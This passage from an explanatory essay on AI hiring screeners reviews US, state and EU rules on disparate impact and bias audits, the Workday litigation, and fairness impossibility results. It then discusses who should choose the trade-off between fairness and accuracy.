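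The opinion does not bind courts. Employers can still face disparate-impact liability, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, though they are now likely to use the Office's arguments in their defence. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and state-law claims remain available.

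The EEOC is also removing older rules. On July 6 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to Ogletree Deakins. In October it sent its proposal to rescind the disparate-impact guidelines to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes this step as bringing the agency close to withdrawing them.

Since 1966, large companies have also had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year by job category. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to end this requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports helped investigators decide where to look, but they couldn't show that a screener was unfair because they covered employees rather than applicants and contained nothing about qualifications. The July proposal also covered the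 record-keeping rules that support the reports, according to Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein (2026). An employer that wants to audit its screener should keep its own records whatever the EEOC requires, because an auditor can't reconstruct lost scores.

### The case against Workday

Private lawsuits matter more now that the federal agency is no longer involved. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability.

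The rulings so far are about who can be sued and on whose behalf, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In 2024, the court accepted that a vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. In 2025, it preliminarily approved a nationwide collective for age claims by applicants aged 40 or over. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims then before her, and held that California law could apply to jobs in other states if the alleged discrimination came from Workday's operations in California.

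If the case reaches that question, job-relatedness will be harder to establish than selection rates, because Workday's clients hire for very different jobs and a score may predict performance in one but not in another. The age claims follow a different rule, under which an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. The complainant can't then win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, so the age claims, which are the largest group, might end without anyone comparing Workday's screener with such an alternative.

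Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, does not rely on discrimination law. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's applicant scores are consumer reports. If they win, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute information about themselves. That could help them correct individual errors, but it would not require a comparison between groups.

### What New York City makes employers compute

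New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known rule that requires an audit. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool.

The city's rules specify the arithmetic. If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate. If the tool produces a score, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

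scoring rate = share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group ÷ highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor does this for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Including the combinations is a strength, because an average by race can hide opposite effects on men and women.

The median is a poor cutoff for most hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But the employer can interview only the 20 highest scorers, who are 16 men and 4 women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, and the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it. A five-point scale makes the mismatch worse. If the median rating is 4, only applicants with a 5 count as above it, even if the employer interviews everybody with a 4.

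The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require employers to fix a low one. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or show that the scores predict job performance. An auditor can pool data from several employers, which may hide gaps in particular jobs. Most importantly, the calculation leaves out qualifications. An employer using the perfect screener from the pool of 200 would have to publish a ratio of 0.6, lower than the ratio close to 1 it would get by choosing people by lottery.

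Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that the city's telephone helpline misdirected most of their test complaints. Mills reports that since January 2026 the department has started its own investigations and issued its first substantial fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. This should lead more employers to publish their ratios, but it won't make the ratios more informative.

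### California, Colorado and Connecticut

California applies its existing discrimination law to automated decisions. According to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026), the regulators' message is that employers remain responsible when AI makes or heavily influences a decision. The state's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from these systems for four years. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results.

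These rules don't prescribe a formula, so an employer can present an audit that is better or worse than New York's, and a court would have to notice the difference. A better audit might compare equally qualified people, but it is easy to miss when an audit doesn't do this. For example, the PYMNTS article reports that about 40,000 more applications from "qualified" Black and Asian candidates would have advanced under equal recommendation rates, but the pymetrics records behind that number contain no measure of qualification.

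Colorado has replaced its broad 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, with SB 26-189, which drops the annual impact assessments, according to *AI Hiring Tools Are Screening Out Millions of Workers* (Ellison, 2026). Mills gives the number SB 26-189 to a Connecticut law. This is almost certainly a mistake, since Colorado puts the year in its bill numbers and Mills's article links to coverage of Connecticut's bill as SB 5. The Connecticut requirement that Mills describes took effect on October 1, 2026. It makes employers disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, but it does not measure qualifications or selection rates.

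States can also enforce disparate-impact law. Mills reports that on September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general jointly declared that the doctrine remains valid under state and federal law. A national employer that follows the EEOC's priorities and stops checking for gaps could still face claims in those states.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment, selection and promotion as high-risk and regulates them before anyone proves discrimination. Their providers have to manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, state how accurate the system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. Where appropriate, they have to describe how it performs for particular groups. Employers have to monitor the system in use, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for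 screening may itself become the provider and take on the provider's heavier duties.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. An employer should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text, because if the postponement was not adopted, the duties already apply.

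The Act comes closer to measuring qualifications than Local Law 144, because a provider has to report accuracy as well as look for bias. But it doesn't define accuracy in hiring or set a largest acceptable gap between groups. A provider could report how often its system agrees with recruiters, which would reveal little about who can do the job. The Act does make a proper audit easier by allowing providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias.

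EU equality law also gives employers slightly more room to use group identity. In *Marschall* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a rule that preferred women for promotion where they were underrepresented and equally qualified, provided that the employer considered each candidate individually and could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that appointed a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex. An employer can therefore sometimes use sex to break a tie, but it can't set a generally lower cutoff for women. To break a tie this way, the employer has to know which candidates are equally qualified, which selection rates don't show.

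## Who should choose the point, and on what grounds

The law limits how an employer may narrow a gap between groups, but someone still has to decide how large a gap to accept. In the pool of 200 applicants, an employer with 78 interviews can reach 66 qualified people with a 20-point gap in interview rates between qualified people in groups A and B, or 59 with no gap. The second option needs a separate cutoff for each group, which US law forbids, but lawful ways of narrowing the gap require the same decision. An auditor can measure both outcomes without knowing which is better.

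### Where the value judgments enter

Somebody has to decide what counts as a qualification, including whether to count credentials, such as an internship, that past discrimination kept from most of group B. Somebody also has to choose the fairness standard, because equal selection rates and equal opportunity favour different applicants.

The next decision is how much accuracy to give up. Narrowing the gap in the pool by one percentage point reduces the number of qualified interviewees by about 0.35. A hospital hiring surgeons and a shop hiring holiday staff could agree on that figure but disagree about whether narrowing the gap is worth the loss.

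Someone also has to bear the burden. If the employer moves nine interviews from A to B, about eight qualified people in A lose theirs. The burden falls on the employer if it instead buys a work test that better identifies B's qualified applicants.

### Why the standards conflict

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers who studied school and job tests half a century ago found that no test could meet all of their definitions of fairness. The conflict between definitions came up again in 2016 over COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had classified Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The software's developer replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

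Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They consider scores that state a probability, and set three conditions:

- **Calibration.** In each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance among the qualified.** Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
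- **Balance among the unqualified.** Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the scores predict perfectly.

The pool of 200 is enough to show why. Half of A and 30% of B are qualified. Let x be the average score of qualified people and y the average score of unqualified people, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of qualified people, so

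0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 in group B

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting that into the second gives 0.4x = 0.4, so x = 1 and y = 0. Every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0, which is perfect prediction. Any other pair of unequal shares gives the same result. If the shares are equal, the two equations become one and many scores satisfy it, including a useless score that is the same for everybody.

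Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the shares are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human scorers too, because it doesn't depend on where the scores come from.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a screener selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified:

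| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Selected people who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |

The first two rows fix the third. In general,

share of unqualified people selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

where p is the share of the group that is qualified, v is the share of selected people who are qualified, and r is the share of qualified people selected. If v and r are the same in both groups but p differs, the result has to differ too, unless the screener lets no unqualified person through.

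This is less bad for employers than it sounds, because equal opportunity holds in the table. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show more generally that calibration is compatible with equalizing one error rate across groups, such as the rate at which qualified people miss out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that this may be the rate that matters for a screening test that leads to a second look. A shortlist is such a test. Interviewing an unqualified applicant takes an hour of the employer's time, but a qualified applicant who isn't interviewed loses the job. An employer could therefore reasonably accept the unequal rates in the last row, although unqualified applicants in B might object to them.

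*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that scores can be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal rates of both kinds of error. But the conflict then reappears in the decisions, because selected candidates from the two groups are not equally likely to be qualified. In the pool, equalising both error rates means that about 81% of A's interviewees are qualified, but only 65% of B's.

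Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of standards can certify fairness. If the groups' data differ at all, the groups will differ on some test that isn't on the list. This is a good reason to distrust a vendor who advertises passing a set of fairness tests. But they count any difference in averages as a violation, including harmless ones, so the proof doesn't show that every screener treats somebody badly.

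### Treating individuals alike

Most people agree that a fair employer treats like cases alike, but this principle doesn't settle which fairness standard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. One side compared people with the same score, and the other compared people who later behaved the same way.

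The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) makes the best case for comparing people with the same score. Hedden imagines giving everyone a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and assigning people at random to two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
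| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads that the algorithm predicts | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The rooms have equal shares of heads, but the algorithm misses far more of them in room B, a 30-point gap by the standard of equal opportunity. Hedden nevertheless concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, because it doesn't use the room in its predictions and nobody could predict better. It violates ten of the eleven statistical standards he examines, including equal opportunity, which leaves only calibration as a possible requirement of fairness.

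This view suggests that an employer should choose a point at the accurate end of the frontier. But an applicant who gets a high score from the pool's imperfect screener has a 90% chance of being qualified if they are in group A and a 75% chance if they are in group B, so the screener isn't calibrated. To fix that without new information, the employer would have to take group membership into account. Hedden says of a similar case that he would be inclined to give up blindness to group membership rather than calibration.

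With 78 interviews, that makes no difference, because every high scorer gets one. With only 50, an employer that followed the calibrated scores would give them all to A. It would interview 45 qualified people, compared with about 42 if it drew lots among all the high scorers. But none of B's 21 qualified high scorers would get an interview. Hedden's argument is about predictions and doesn't settle such decisions. Anyone who wants employers to treat individuals alike has to say whether that means treating people alike when they have the same application, as US law requires, or when they have the same probability of being qualified.

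The usual objection is that race and sex affect people's schooling and careers, whereas rooms don't affect how coins land. Hedden accepts this, but replies that a single fair algorithm that violates a standard is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require the standard. That is right, but a standard could still be necessary for real social groups. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's conclusion doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use.

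Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between the two. She argues that if the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. It is probably best for an auditor to treat a gap the same way, as a reason to investigate further before reaching a conclusion.

### Helping groups that discrimination has held back

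Hellman also argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that people who deal with victims of injustice have a moral reason not to carry that injustice into a new area of life. An employer that relies on the internship may have had no part in keeping B's applicants out of it, but its decision takes another opportunity from them. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson has a similar concern, based on consequences. He argues that inequality along racial lines does harm, so employers should care whether they perpetuate it.

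These arguments favour moving towards equality on the frontier, but they don't say how far. Wilms and Heitz list four principles that philosophers use for distributing benefits, and applying them to the pool gives quite different answers. Here the benefit is a qualified person's chance of an interview, which starts at 90% in A and 70% in B:

| Principle | Aim | Interviews to move from A to B |
|---|---|---|
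| Egalitarian | Make the groups equal | 9 |
| Rawlsian | Make the worse-off group as well off as possible | 9 |
| Sufficientarian | Bring every group up to a minimum | 6 if the minimum is 72.5%, none if it is 70% |
| Prioritarian | Give extra weight to the worse-off group | None, unless one qualified person in B counts for more than 7.2 in A |

The prioritarian figure comes from the effect of moving one interview from A to B, which loses 0.9 qualified people from A and gains 0.125 from B. A person could therefore care several times as much about B's applicants as about A's and still oppose moving any interviews.

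The main objection to this view is that qualified people in A lose interviews even though they may have done nothing wrong, and group membership is a crude guide to who has suffered from discrimination. In the abstract of a talk posted as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel adds that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone offer a version that largely avoids the objection. In the Encyclopedia's summary, they call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its users could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The work test is such an improvement, since it halves the gap and finds three more qualified people. The case for asking employers to help disadvantaged groups by gathering better information is therefore much stronger than the case for asking them to reassign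 interviews by group.

### Selecting for performance and tackling inequality elsewhere

Hedden compares the problem to congestion charging. A charge for driving at rush hour reduces traffic but burdens poorer drivers more. A city would do better to keep the full charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to exempt poorer drivers. Similarly, an employer could choose the people most likely to do the job well while governments improve schools and redistribute income.

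This view also supports choosing the accurate end of the frontier, but for a different reason. In principle, it allows using group membership when that improves predictions, so it would support giving all 50 interviews to A if the law allowed it.

More accurate predictions sometimes help disadvantaged groups without any further adjustment. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2019 paper on discrimination law cites an estimate that better predictions could let New York jail 42% fewer people before trial without more crime, with most of the benefit going to Black and Hispanic defendants. A court can release more people, but an employer with 78 interviews can't give everyone a better chance. In hiring, greater accuracy helps group B only if predictions about its members improve.

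But perhaps nobody will tackle inequality elsewhere. Hedden concedes that the better policy may be politically impossible and that changing the algorithm may then be second best, although he denies that fairness itself requires this change. Also, a tax cut can repay a driver for a congestion charge, but it can't easily replace a job, because work gives people experience and contacts that future employers will count as qualifications.

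Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. He would rather ask how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. An interview might then matter more for someone who has been out of work for a year than for someone with three other offers, whichever group they belong to. An employer rarely knows enough about applicants' lives to take this approach, but a government studying the effects of screeners could.

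### Whether measured accuracy can be trusted

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone rejects the trade-off as people usually describe it. In a draft paper, *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) points out that a model predicts a stand-in, such as similarity to current employees, for what the employer wants. If the stand-in is biased, a correction that lowers measured accuracy may improve the choice of workers. For example, at the retailer whose managers underrated women's potential, raising some of those ratings should improve both equality and performance.

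Bias can enter through something as ordinary as a reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an employer that asks for references from past managers, who are quicker to call women unreliable than men who miss work just as often. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendations for one racial group. An algorithm could learn that these students do better than their letters suggest only if it had information about race, so correcting the bias may require information that the law restricts.

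On this view, an employer shouldn't choose a point on the measured frontier until it has checked the measure. But a corrected frontier can still involve a trade-off. Suppose that managers overlooked ten qualified people in B, all with low scores, so that B has 40 qualified people instead of 30:

| | With the managers' measure | With the corrected measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before moving any interviews | 20 points | 37.5 points |
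| Qualified interviewees lost per point of gap closed | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Qualified interviewees lost by closing the whole gap | 7 | about 10 |

Correcting the bias means that each step towards equality reduces accuracy less, as one would expect from Cofone's argument. It also reveals a larger gap, so full equality reduces accuracy more than it seemed to before the correction.

Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that standards such as equal opportunity already include accuracy and so can't conflict with it. Equal opportunity compares accuracy between groups, so an employer can meet it by getting worse at recognising qualified people in group A.

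Anyone who holds this view also has to explain how to measure the bias. Without independent evidence, an employer or a critic could assume whatever bias supports the result they want. A work test or the later performance of people with the same rating can provide that evidence.

### The employer, the developer and the legislature

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms quantify trade-offs that used to be hidden, so someone now has to say which trade-off is acceptable. Official guidance rarely specifies this. Bambauer and Zarsky write in *Fair-Enough AI* that most policy documents on AI criticise particular kinds of unfairness but avoid setting priorities among them.

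The employer knows the job best. It can judge how much harm a poor hire would do, pay for a better test, and set the cutoff. But it doesn't bear the full consequences of its mistakes, because it usually keeps no further record of the qualified people it turns away. Rejected applicants also have no say in how the employer chooses.

A model's developer can change how names and dialects affect the model's output, which most employers can't. Removing that effect is a reasonable job for the developer, since hardly anyone defends it. But the developer shouldn't choose the point on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because it doesn't know which qualifications matter for a particular job or how many applicants the employer can interview. Its choice would also affect applicants to thousands of employers at once.

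A legislature has the best claim to decide matters of principle, because voters can remove its members. Congress has ruled out separate cutoffs but left open how much accuracy an employer has to give up for a smaller gap. A fixed numerical limit on the gap would be a poor way to settle that question, because the accuracy lost would vary widely with the job and the available tests. In the pool, meeting a ten-point limit with a lottery means interviewing about 17 fewer qualified applicants, while meeting it with the work test means interviewing three more.

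It would make more sense for the legislature to choose the standard and the permitted methods, and for each employer to choose a point within those limits and publish it with its reasons. Applicants, unions and courts could then challenge the employer's choice. Publication would make it harder for an employer to claim that a choice that suited it was technically necessary, though it wouldn't make the employer impartial.

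### What the people affected would choose

Applicants suffer most of the harm, so their views should count. But their interests conflict, and there is little evidence about which trade-offs they would accept.

The most recent evidence, on a related question, comes from *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026), in which a language model played people of different races, gender identities and political views in everyday situations. The researchers collected 506 cases in which the model behaved differently depending on the group it was playing. They then showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and asked which case in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. The participants made 8,010 choices.

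The size of the difference between groups had little influence on these choices. It correlated with priority for political views (0.26), but not clearly for race (0.04) or gender (0.06). People gave more priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where every member of a group behaved the same way. If they think about hiring in the same way, a rule based only on the size of a gap, such as the four-fifths rule, will miss much of what concerns them.

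When different participants saw the same pair, they made the same choice 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The combined ranking still showed some real agreement, with 70 cases clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 in randomly shuffled data.

Some participants also dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they held. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, and another thought it realistic. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend using such rankings to guide further investigation, not as the only basis for deciding whether a difference is harmful.

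Nobody asked participants how many qualified interviewees they would give up for a smaller gap, and the sample had about twice as many liberals as conservatives. A more direct study could show people the outcomes for the pool of 200 and ask them to choose one without knowing which group they would belong to. It could then tell them their group and ask again, to see how much self-interest changes their choice.

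### When nobody chooses

Suppose a small firm pastes résumés into a chatbot, asks for ratings from 1 to 5 and interviews everyone rated 4 or higher. Its selections have some level of accuracy and some gap between groups, although nobody there has thought about either. Both depend on the model's training, the wording of the request and a cutoff that somebody picked because it sounded sensible. Recent models often favour women slightly, while the direction for race varies more between models and tests. The developer was presumably trying to prevent discriminatory answers in general and did not consider how many qualified men and women this firm should interview.

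Inheriting the developer's balance between fairness and accuracy isn't always worse for a firm than choosing its own. The developer may have taken more care over discrimination than the firm would have, and the firm might choose badly. In most name-swap experiments on language models, the gaps are no larger than those among human recruiters.

But an inherited balance can reduce fairness without improving accuracy, for example if the model reacts to names, and none of the four ethical views justifies accepting that. The balance can also shift when the developer updates the model, without anyone at the firm noticing. If thousands of firms use the same model with similar instructions, a qualified applicant whom it underrates may be rejected by all of them. A firm that inherited its balance also cannot explain to that applicant why it accepted this gap instead of a smaller one.

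The law gives some employers a reason not to audit their models, because an audit that reveals a preference for one group can become evidence against an employer that keeps using the model. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by requiring employers to keep the records an audit needs, and by letting courts give credit to employers that test their screening models and act on the results, as California's regulations do.

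A small firm can't test thousands of applicants, but it can write down which qualifications matter and why it set the cutoff where it did. It can also ask its vendor how often the screener rejects qualified people in each group for similar jobs. If the vendor doesn't know, the firm can have a recruiter review a random sample of the applications the screener rejected before it notifies the applicants.
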